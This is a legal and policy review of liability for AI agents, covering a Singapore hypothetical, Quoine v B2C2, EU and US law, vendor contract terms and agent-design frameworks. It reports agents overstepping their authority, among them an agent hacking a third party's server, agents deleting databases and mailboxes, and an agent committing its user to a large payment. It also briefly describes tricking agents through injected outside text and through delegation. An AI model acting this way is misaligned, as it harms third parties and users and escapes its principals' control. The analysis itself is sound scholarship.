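Some members took the more radical view that, because everyone knows agents do unexpected things, the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, and whoever develops, deploys or uses an agent has accepted the risk. They also pointed out that autonomy is a design choice, since Y didn't have to give its agent a tool for navigating the whole web.

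This is a good argument for expecting more care from Y, but it goes too far as a rule about damages. "Something unexpected" isn't a type of harm, and if it were, hardly any loss would be too remote. The rule would also apply to Alice, because Y's terms warned her that the agent might take unexpected actions. A more modest version avoids both problems by requiring providers to consider more types of harm the more their agents can do. For example, a provider would have to consider break-ins if its agent can use any website, but not if it can only draft messages.

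### Paying without proof of fault

The group recognised that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the hypothetical had taken reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the loss with Z and its customers, who had no say in how the agent worked. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that anybody was careless. They would still have to show that the agent caused their loss and, depending on the rules, might also have to prove a defect.

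In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay although he had not been negligent. The rule makes people strictly liable if they bring something dangerous onto their land and it escapes. Some members found this a useful comparison for an agent that acts outside its instructions. Others hesitated to call agents dangerous in the same sense, and the comparison does seem weak for a program that mostly books restaurants.

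The group considered a system in which several companies share liability and a victim can claim from any of them. Suppose the break-in costs Z and its customers S$300,000, and the law makes Y and the model developer jointly liable. The victims claim the whole sum from Y. Y then starts contribution proceedings, in which a court divides the loss between the two companies, partly according to what each controlled. If the court assigns 60% to Y and 40% to the developer, Y gets S$120,000 back. The companies still have to argue about training, scaffolding and prompts, but the victims already have their money. If the developer can't pay, Y bears the full loss.

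Contribution proceedings can take a long time, so the group also discussed naming one company to pay first, either because it has the most money or because it is closest to the victims. In this case those might be different companies. The model developer may be far richer, but Y chose the tools and has the contract with Alice. If Y is small and uninsured, it could go bankrupt while waiting for the developer's share.

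The main argument for strict liability is compensation. Z's customers can't examine a model's training, and the companies that can are better able to spread the cost through prices or insurance. Members also expected clearer rules to give users confidence and to encourage providers to limit what their agents can do.

Opponents replied that strict liability treats a company that tested its agent thoroughly no better than one that didn't. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a commentary by a Singapore government technology official, goes further and claims that companies would lose their incentive to test properly, because the payout is the same either way. That is true of each incident, but testing still saves money by preventing incidents. A provider whose agent causes two such break-ins a year would pay S$600,000, while a careless competitor with ten would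 pay S$3 million. The objection is stronger if companies expect to avoid paying the full amount, for example by going bankrupt, because they may then gamble on not testing.

Unlimited liability is a more serious worry. An agent might publish the files of thousands of people in several countries, whereas a reservoir can flood only the land around it. Companies may refuse to offer useful agents if they can't estimate what a failure would cost. The group therefore considered capping the amount, restricting liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, and limiting it by the number of steps between the agent and the victim. Such limits can exclude people who should be covered. If the law covered only the first step, Z might recover its losses because the agent attacked it directly, while the customers whose data leaked might get nothing.

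Strict liability for companies might also make users careless, since Alice would pay nothing whatever she told her agent to do. The law could address this by making the companies compensate Z first, then letting them recover money from a user who, unlike Alice, had ordered the break-in or ignored a clear warning.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that none of this calls for a completely new system. He thinks AI largely resembles traditional products, and that the law needs specific adjustments mostly for very complex systems and those that mainly benefit others. He compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Courts already have ways to handle that uncertainty, and he thinks they can extend them to AI.

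Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American product law, a manufacturer is generally liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care, while a claim about a bad design usually requires a comparison with a safer alternative. This would help Z's customers if they could show that the data was inadequate, but to do that they would need to know what the model was trained on. It wouldn't help them if the fault lay in Y's scaffolding. Herbosch also stresses that some victims have less control than others. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, but a hospital patient may not even know that an AI system is involved. Alice is like the driver and Z's customers are like the patient, which is a good reason to protect the customers more than her.

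### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

Negligence mostly concerns what people did before the agent acted. Other legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended at the time, and these are difficult to apply when only software was involved. The leading Singapore case is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal considered a very unusual deal between two trading programs.

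Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then lost access to outside prices and stopped supplying the market with normal offers. The exchange's software flagged some customers who traded with borrowed money as being in financial trouble, and automatically bought the currency Ether for them at the best available price. The available offers came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per Ether so that his software would keep running if the market was nearly empty. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoins, so the customers paid roughly 250 times the normal price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

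A court can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and at what he or anyone running it learned before the contracts were made. IMDA's summary mentions only the time of programming, but the later period matters too, because otherwise a company could discover that its software was exploiting a mistake and let it run. The majority found that Boonen had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake and had learned of the fault only afterwards. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

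Judge Jonathan Mance disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he found the answer obvious. Boonen himself had e-mailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them don't agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which means it always gave the same output for the same input. With such a program, it makes sense to ask what the programmer had in mind. Suppose the agent of Alice's fitness studio offers her a S$20 class for S$5,000, and her own agent accepts. If a language model came up with the price, no programmer thought about it. The majority's question may then have no useful answer unless somebody at the studio noticed the price before the sale, and the studio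 could benefit from its agent's unpredictability. Mance's question can still be answered, because any reasonable person would see that S$5,000 was a mistake. But as IMDA notes, his approach gives businesses less certainty, because they would have to guess which surprising bargains a court would later call unreasonable.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, give a broader reason not to look for a state of mind inside the software. They argue that legal intent has never simply meant what goes on in someone's head. In one American case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm claimed he was joking, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. Judges could likewise treat an AI agent's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute them to the people or companies behind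 it, without making the agent a legal person.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's act as intentional, which Mondaq summarises: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was used. Alice's agent would score highly on at least the first two, since it went far beyond her request and kept going when the document was unavailable. But these factors don't help a court decide whether to attribute the hack to Alice or to Y. If a court treated Alice as the employer and the agent as her employee, she might have to pay for a crime she had tried to prevent. The IMDA group briefly considered the law of agency and then concentrated on contract and negligence.

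*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) focuses on how to divide responsibility between the parties. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care but thinks it can't settle how much each party should pay. He proposes that courts read the interaction log to find where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had authorised the agent to contact people but not to commit him to a payment of that size.

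Yao compares an agent that changes its plan without checking with the user to an employee who leaves his route on a private errand, for which the employer is generally not liable. Alice had authorised the agent only to book a class and open one document, so on this view the break-in would not be her act. The claim would shift to the companies that built an agent able to change its plan without asking. Yao would judge them by whether they had made the agent check its limits, confirm important changes of plan and keep a usable log. The log would be less favourable to Alice if she had written "get me into that class whatever it takes", although few people would read even that as permission to hack a server.

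## Laws and contract terms that move responsibility between builders and customers

In the Singapore hypothetical, the victims had no contract with the company that built Alice's agent. A business that buys an agent has a contract, usually one the vendor wrote, that largely determines what the business can recover when the agent fails. Legislation increasingly determines what everyone else can recover. Contract terms and legislation were both changing in 2026, sometimes in opposite directions.

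### What business customers agree to

In autumn 2026, Meta published new commercial terms for businesses that advertise, run pages or answer customers through its products. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the AI clause, under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features. A business that disagreed was supposed to stop using Meta's products commercially. The terms were due to start on 30 October, then on 20 November. On 10 November, Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that Meta had paused them.

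National Law Review also describes Meta's separate Business AI Terms, which include an indemnity requiring the customer to cover Meta's losses and legal costs if somebody brings a claim over the customer's AI agent. Suppose the lamp shop used such an agent on WhatsApp, and it promised a refund that the returns policy rules out. The buyer could sue the shop, and if she also sued Meta, the shop might have to pay for Meta's defence. The terms also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and various indirect losses, as far as the law allows.

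OpenAI's terms for a comparable product, ChatGPT Business Hub, cover data on how companies' websites appear in ChatGPT and a "Business Agent", a chatbot for one particular business. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, lawyers thought the 10 November version could make publishers give up unrelated claims, such as copyright claims. OpenAI said it had not intended that and changed the wording on 18 November. Under the revised terms, customers still release OpenAI from claims arising from their own Business Agent. One lawyer told Digiday that customers could still sue for money but could not ask a court to stop OpenAI from using certain customer data.

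Public pressure evidently works better than a small customer's objections. But the critics of both companies were mostly worried about their own content, so the same pressure may do little to change clauses about an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's terms leave much of the checking to the customer. Its separate terms for schools make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to warn users to check factual claims before relying on them. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that a new usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people. The policy also applies to companies that build products on Claude, and their own users' behavior can put them in breach. The oversight requirement may prevent harm, but it also puts a company that skipped the human check at a disadvantage from the start of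 any dispute with Anthropic.

Vendors offer customers some protection, but mainly against intellectual property claims. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes Anthropic's January 2024 terms, which promised to defend paying customers against claims that Claude or its output infringed a patent, trade secret, trademark or copyright. The promise did not cover other errors, such as an agent issuing a wrong refund. It also excluded combinations of Claude with technology from outside Anthropic, and nearly every agent includes such technology.

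Suppliers usually provide software "as is", according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance for companies that buy agents. This means they don't promise that the software is accurate or suitable for the customer's purpose. They also exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. The guide's example of a loss these exclusions cover is an agent deleting a database. Customers often have no right to see the agent's logs, though they may have to explain its behavior to a regulator.

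Suppose the lamp shop pays its software firm £60 a month, and the contract caps liability at a year's fees. Over one weekend, a fault in the firm's code makes the agent issue £9,000 in duplicate refunds. Even if the shop proves the fault and no exclusion applies, it can recover at most £720. Losing the shop as a customer should therefore worry the firm more than the claim.

Liability caps have a reasonable purpose. A firm that charges £60 a month can't insure every customer's entire business, and it doesn't know which customers will give the agent access to a large bank account. With unlimited liability, it would have to charge careful customers for the risks that careless ones take. But this is a better reason to cap the amount than to make the customer solely responsible, and it depends on the customer having been able to notice the risk. The shop can limit its own payment key, but it can't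 inspect the firm's code for a fault that repeats refunds. Clifford Chance expects large buyers to win higher caps, audit rights and wider indemnities, but concedes that this may not be possible with off-the-shelf tools.

### People who never signed

Disclaimers and liability caps don't bind people outside the contract. According to a law firm's series on AI agents on Mondaq, contracts between businesses and vendors don't bind consumers or regulators, and courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from the party that designed or controlled the agent. If a shop's faulty agent publishes a customer's address, she can sue the shop, the software firm or both, as long as she has a legal claim against them.

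The contract takes effect afterwards, when the companies settle up with each other. Suppose she wins £20,000 from the software firm. If the shop has promised to indemnify the firm, the firm can recover that money from the shop, even though a court found the firm liable. If the shop is bankrupt, the firm bears the loss, so an indemnity is useful only if the company that gave it can pay. According to an opinion piece in The Observer, many executives mistakenly believe a vendor's indemnity protects them from lawsuits. It can only reimburse them, and almost certainly only up to a limit.

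Insurance could fill some of these gaps, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors, which applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. These exclusions affect a shop only if its own insurer adopts them, so the shop has to check its policy at each renewal. Ordinary general liability policies also tend to exclude lost data, so a company like PocketOS would need specialised cover even without an AI exclusion. Some insurers now sell policies for mistakes by AI systems, and they have reason to ask about approval gates and backups before setting a price.

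### The EU's new product liability rules

European law limits how far these contracts can shift responsibility. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless, and no contract can exclude or limit this liability. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

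Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and victims will sue under those national laws. If a state is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they couldn't override that law's clear wording.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats it as one, and its preamble expressly includes AI systems and cloud software. A refund agent that a shop uses through a browser is therefore a product, and so is the language model inside it.

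A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its instructions, its interaction with other products and its ability to learn after sale. One mistake doesn't prove that an agent is defective, but a warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't by itself make a defective agent safe. A court might ask whether people can reasonably expect a mail agent to obey a plain request to stop, and the answer is probably yes.

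Component makers can also be liable. If a defective model makes the whole agent defective, the victim can claim from both the model developer and the agent's builder, and either may have to pay the full amount. The model developer is not liable if the defect comes from the agent's overall design or from instructions the builder gave the developer. A missing approval gate would usually be that kind of defect. The builder can't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced a fault after the sale, because it still controls the agent through updates.

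A company becomes the manufacturer of somebody else's product if it makes a "substantial modification" outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts the product on the market or into service. Where no product safety rule defines the term, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a danger. If the lamp shop connects a payment key through a menu the software firm provides for that purpose, the firm has foreseen the change. A consultant who changes a drafting-only agent so that it pays refunds, and then sells it to other shops, has probably become a manufacturer.

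The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

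The most useful evidence about an agent is often its trajectory, the record of what it did. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a firm that never kept the trajectory might argue that it has nothing to hand over. The rule for technically complex cases helps the victim in that situation, since the missing record is one reason she can't prove her case. Requiring such records by law would be safer, because a firm then couldn't benefit from not keeping them.

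### The two deletions under the directive

The new rules would help very little with either of the year's best-known deletions, even if both had happened after 9 December and involved newly released products.

The directive compensates only individuals, so neither PocketOS nor its customers that are companies could claim for the database. A sole trader who runs a car rental business is an individual but couldn't claim for business data either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A renter who arrived on Saturday and couldn't get the car she had booked has lost time and perhaps money, but none of her own property or private data. All of them would have to rely on contracts, negligence or other national rules.

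Legislators excluded professional data partly because they feared too many lawsuits. Companies can also insure themselves, keep backups and negotiate contracts, at least in theory. But small companies often have to accept the same standard terms as consumers. If the vendor's terms and the directive both exclude a sole trader's lost data, the trader may have no effective claim.

A private mailbox is closer to what the directive protects. If Summer Yue's agent had permanently deleted ten years of her personal e-mail in Europe, she could claim the cost of restoring it, and national law would decide whether she could also claim for distress over messages she could never replace. If the mail service still had everything in its trash folder, the deletion would cause her no financial loss. The preamble also excludes data that a person uses partly for work. Many people receive payslips, client messages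 and family photographs in the same mailbox, so a court would have to decide whether to apply the exclusion to the whole mailbox or to each message separately. Judging each message separately would be fairer, because a family photograph is still personal when there is a work e-mail in the same mailbox.

Yue would face another obstacle, because the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw's volunteers therefore have a good defence. Its sponsors and its support from OpenAI make that defence less certain, but sponsorship alone doesn't obviously make a free project a commercial activity. If a company sold a mail assistant based on OpenClaw, it would be liable for defects in the free code it included, while the volunteers who wrote the code would remain exempt. A commercial supplier of the model could also be liable, but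 only if the model itself was defective. If OpenClaw's summary dropped a rule because of a flaw in the scaffolding, a claim against the model's supplier would probably fail.

The exemption is right for volunteers, since few people would contribute to a free project if one bad fix could cost them their savings. But it leaves users who install the software themselves with less protection than those who buy it from a shop.

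### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. It also affects liability, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective under the Product Liability Directive.

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The software firm that sells the refund agent is a provider, and the lamp shop is a deployer. If the shop had built the agent itself and used it under its own name, it would be both. A consumer like Alice, who uses an assistant to book a class, is neither. Some members of the Singapore group similarly preferred to call such a person a user.

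Most of the Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or judge creditworthiness. An agent that refunds lamps normally isn't one. A deployer takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- it puts its own name on the system;
- it modifies the system substantially, in a way the provider had not planned when it assessed the system;
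- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The lamp shop could easily end up in the third situation. Suppose the owner is hiring and tells the general office agent to read 80 applications and reject the weakest 60. She has changed only a prompt, but because the agent now selects job applicants, she may have become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then give her the information she needs, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. A small shop would find it very hard to meet a provider's duties, which include risk management and technical documentation. The rule makes sense, since the software firm never tested the agent for recruitment, but few shop owners would expect a new prompt to have this effect.

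Changes to scaffolding, such as adding memory, tools or instructions, rarely make a company the provider of the underlying model, because they don't involve retraining it. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, though the Observer objects that this does not show whether the AI's answer is right for them. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machines. Until December 2027, a shop owner who delegates her hiring to an AI agent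 does not have to meet those duties, though discrimination and data protection law already applies to her.

### What American courts have decided

The United States has no general statute on liability for AI agents, and lawyers disagree about how much existing law settles. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, claims that courts have consistently held companies responsible for the tools they use, but its main example, *Moffatt*, is a Canadian decision. Mondaq calls the question of who is responsible for an agent unsettled, which seems more accurate.

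Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Mondaq reports. Under this law, the lamp shop couldn't defeat a claim by arguing that the agent decided on its own to publish a customer's address. The customer would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability, and the shop could still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the fault with someone else.

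In practice, the foreseeability defence that AB 316 permits may be close to the defence it prohibits. A software firm could argue that "nobody could have predicted that the model would do this", which sounds a lot like "the model did it by itself". Courts will probably have to distinguish evidence about what the firm could have known from the argument that the model's independence excuses the firm. If they accept that argument whenever a lawyer presents it as evidence about foreseeability, AB 316 will achieve little.

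Two federal cases show how courts may apply older law to AI companies. One began in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with an AI companion for months. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims go ahead, including those against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology and support. According to the Observer, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the content of the conversations. The alleged design defects included having no age check and no way to report problems. The judge also found that the companies owed users a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk and could do something about it.

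The distinction between design and content could also help people who suffer losses through an agent. They could point to a missing approval gate or an overly powerful tool without arguing about why the model produced a particular sentence. But the judge ruled only that the mother could pursue her claims, assuming the facts she alleged were true. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

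In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant alleged discrimination by Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. Workday was not his prospective employer, but the court let him proceed on the theory that it could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Dickinson Wright notes that a computer program is not an agent in this sense under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, but a company that performs part of an employer's hiring can be one. The ruling did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

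*Mobley* weakens the idea that the customer alone, and not the vendor, is responsible for what the software does. Loyal Agents, a project that collects AI companies' terms, quotes a clause from OpenAI's agreement with business customers, under which the two "are not legal partners or agents". Such a clause may matter between the two companies, but courts generally look at what one company actually does for another, whatever their contract calls the relationship. A vendor whose software rejects job applicants for an employer therefore can't rely on that clause alone to avoid responsibility to the applicants, who never saw the contract.

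In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in November 2025, Amazon sued over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon for customers who have logged in. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permission, while Amazon argued that the agent also needs Amazon's consent to access the site. If Amazon is right, a builder could break the law even when its agent does exactly what the user wants, but a ruling for Perplexity would leave websites with less power to exclude agents they consider unsafe. Neither outcome would settle who pays when a shopping agent orders the wrong thing.

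### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American hacking law fits agents poorly. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

On 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal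 and state attorneys general could seek injunctions. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article.

It is unclear whose recklessness would make an operator liable. An agent can't be reckless in the ordinary legal sense, which involves consciously disregarding a risk. Before the announcement, Hawley wrote in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That standard is easier to apply because a court can examine what a person knew when she gave the agent its task and access.

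The words "had reason to know" matter for developers because, if only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by not testing whether its models can hack. Under the broader standard, ignorance would give it little protection if similar companies had already found the risk. OpenAI had trained the models and was running them on hacking tests, so it would have had trouble denying that it knew what they could do. The dispute would probably be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

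The bill mainly concerns agents that break into other people's systems, so it would do little for the victims of the two deletions. Yue had given her agent access to her own mailbox, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's data used PocketOS's own key. A prosecutor might argue that the second agent exceeded what PocketOS had authorised, but most people would call that an accident rather than hacking.

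Two other bills are easy to confuse with it. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would have the federal standards institute identify or develop technical standards for giving agents limited authority, revoking it and checking what they did. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) treats liability for an agent's mistakes as an open question under that bill, for example when a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she expected. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the LEAD Act would let states keep or adopt stronger protections.

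### Builders or deployers

Hawley argues that AI companies should be liable for faulty products, as carmakers and toymakers already are, and predicts that they would then train their agents more carefully. Builders also know more than business customers, who have the least visibility into how the model behaves, according to National Law Review. Meta's proposed clause would nonetheless have made those customers responsible for the model's errors. A builder can also protect thousands of customers with one repair, as Railway did when it delayed deletions.

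Builders can fairly reply that customers choose the task. The same agent may sort holiday photographs for one customer and manage payroll for another, and only the customer knows how much harm a mistake would do. If builders had to pay for every loss, they might withdraw the agent from all but the safest uses or charge every customer for the payroll risk. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. President Trump has made a similar argument against new regulation.

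Liability adds to the price of an agent. Without it, somebody still pays for what an agent destroys, and that person may not have benefited from the agent. A builder that has to include expected damage in its price also has a reason to reduce that damage. The objection about price is stronger against liability without fault than against the AI LEAD Act's requirement of reasonable care, which a careful builder can satisfy. It is also stronger for small builders, who can't absorb one large judgment as OpenAI could.

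Deployers also have some control. The lamp shop decided to let an agent pay refunds, gave it the access it needed and saved a clerk's wages. The customer knows the shop and may never have heard of the software firm. If the shop paid nothing for the agent's mistakes, it would have little reason to set a spending limit or read the warnings. Clifford Chance advises businesses with weak contracts to keep agents away from irreversible actions and to have people review important decisions.

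Human review has limits, however. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing in September that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise in detail. He was talking mainly about AI companies, which have far more staff and expertise than a lamp shop. If even they rely on other AI systems to watch their agents, a court shouldn't expect a clerk to catch everything. Making deployers pay might still improve products indirectly, if they switched to vendors with safer agents. But a shop can't easily compare how well products preserve its instructions during compaction, so it will probably choose on price.

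Both companies control part of the risk, so the shared liability that the Singapore group considered makes sense here too. They would divide the loss according to what each could have changed. The software firm would bear the £9,000 in duplicate refunds that its code caused, up to a cap that reflects more than a year's fees. The shop would bear the cost of a refund that its clerk approved after reading a clear description of it. If a clause makes the shop solely responsible, the shop bears both losses and the firm has less reason to fix its code.

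## Proposed rules for agent design: the UN University report and Singapore's framework

Contracts and liability rules mostly determine who pays after an agent does damage. In 2026, several public bodies also published advice on how to build and run agents so that less goes wrong. The most detailed proposal about scaffolding comes from Jia'an Liu of the United Nations University Institute in Macau. Liu's report is not UN policy, and according to its disclaimer, its views do not necessarily reflect the university's positions.

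### Eight layers and three approvals

Liu divides an agent into eight layers, each of which answers a different question.

| Layer | Question | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Which model writes the text and requests the tools? | A cheap model or a stronger one |
| 2. Provider access | How do requests reach the model, and could another replace it? | What happens when the model developer's service is down |
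| 3. Context | What does the model receive at each step? | Whether the returns policy is always included |
| 4. Tools | What can the agent reach, and in what form? | A tool that refunds one order or any account |
| 5. Governance | When may a requested action go ahead? | A gate for refunds over £50 |
| 6. Orchestration | How does the loop run, delegate and stop? | How often the agent may retry a failed refund |
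| 7. Session | What persists after an interruption? | How long the firm keeps the trajectory |
| 8. Entry points | How do people start, watch and stop the agent? | Who can stop it on a Sunday |

The layers are useful as a checklist of decisions but less useful for sorting failures, because one failure often involves several layers. For example, the false note about broken lamps persisted between sessions (layer 7), reached the model through the context (layer 3) and did damage because no gate held the refund (layer 5).

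Liu also lists eight kinds of risk in the scaffolding. Five appear in the cases above: outside text that the model treats as an instruction, keys that allow too much access, corrupted memory, small errors that add up, and agents that pursue a task beyond what the user authorised. The other three are compaction that nobody can inspect, delegation to sub-agents, and compromised third-party components.

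Delegation is risky because a sub-agent may have more access than the agent that called it. Suppose the lamp shop's main agent can only read orders, but it can pass a task to a bookkeeping agent whose key also lets it issue refunds. A customer who tricks the first agent may then get money through the second. Liu recommends an explicit list of permissions for each delegated task and a limit on how far agents can pass work along.

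The central proposal is to approve the model, the scaffolding configuration and the application separately. At present, an organisation that approves a model or an "AI system" may also be approving whatever tools and permissions somebody attaches to it. The lamp shop's owner might choose a model because it writes polite e-mails, but that doesn't justify giving it a payment key.

Separate approvals would be dangerous if people assumed that acceptable parts make an acceptable whole. The experiments on scaffolding show that the same model can behave very differently in two products. Liu also recommends that institutions test the model and the scaffolding as a pair, which avoids this mistake. A change of model should therefore reopen the approval of the configuration, so the proposal involves more work than it first appears to.

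### What Liu asks institutions to do

For each agent, Liu wants a written record of the tools, permissions, memory files, retention rules and other settings. Without this record, an investigator may know which model was running but not what it was allowed to do. Liu also wants institutions that leave out a standard protection, such as a limit on the number of steps, to record the omission as an accepted risk. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for accountability, because it requires someone to accept the risk.

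Liu recommends giving an agent only the tools and keys its task requires, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. Liu also recommends that once the agent has read untrusted text, the software refuse sensitive actions or send them to a person. This rule would work badly for the lamp shop, because every refund starts with a stranger's e-mail. If a clerk had to approve every refund, the agent would save her little time. The firm could instead have software check each refund against the order and send only the larger ones to her.

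Liu also wants people to be able to stop an agent halfway through a task without it repeating a destructive action or continuing without being asked. Where possible, they should be able to undo what it did. A shop can't easily take back a refund, but it could hold each one for a few hours before paying, much as Railway now delays deletions.

Liu asks institutions to keep trajectories and the summaries that compaction produces. Some summaries are unreadable by design, such as the encoded ones that one of OpenAI's developer services returns. For these, Liu asks institutions to record at least the model and settings that produced them. If a rule was lost, that record would identify the source, but it would not show whether any rule was lost.

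Liu advises buyers not to choose by benchmark scores alone. A product with slightly higher scores may be the worse choice if the buyer can't inspect its records, interrupt it safely or switch to another model. These demands should depend on the risk, so an agent that only searches internal documents needs far less scrutiny than one that sends messages or changes a database.

### Singapore's framework

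IMDA, which published the Singapore lawyers' discussion paper, also advises organisations that build or buy agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It released version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated the framework again on 5 June.

IMDA asks organisations to decide before deployment whether a task suits an agent. They should consider how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much freedom the agent has and how much untrusted material it reads. One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a company that sorted its own IT requests this way. Its agent handles 60% of them without an engineer, though a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

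Dayos puts password resets in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. That is debatable, since an impostor who obtains a reset can copy files before anyone reverses it. An organisation that sorts tasks by reversibility has to consider whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and that users not give an agent more access than they have themselves. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's engineers stayed within that limit, because Kiro had the same permissions they did. Many agents need much less access than the limit allows.

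IMDA wants human supervisors to approve irreversible or otherwise serious actions before the software takes them, based on short requests that make the risk clear. If nobody is available to approve, the software should block the action by default. This rule would have helped while Alice was asleep, provided the software had identified the break-in as an action that needed approval.

IMDA suggests tracking how often supervisors reject requests and how quickly they answer, since a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping. The rejection rate alone is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Code's users. The lamp shop could learn more by occasionally slipping a wrong refund into the clerk's queue and seeing whether she catches it.

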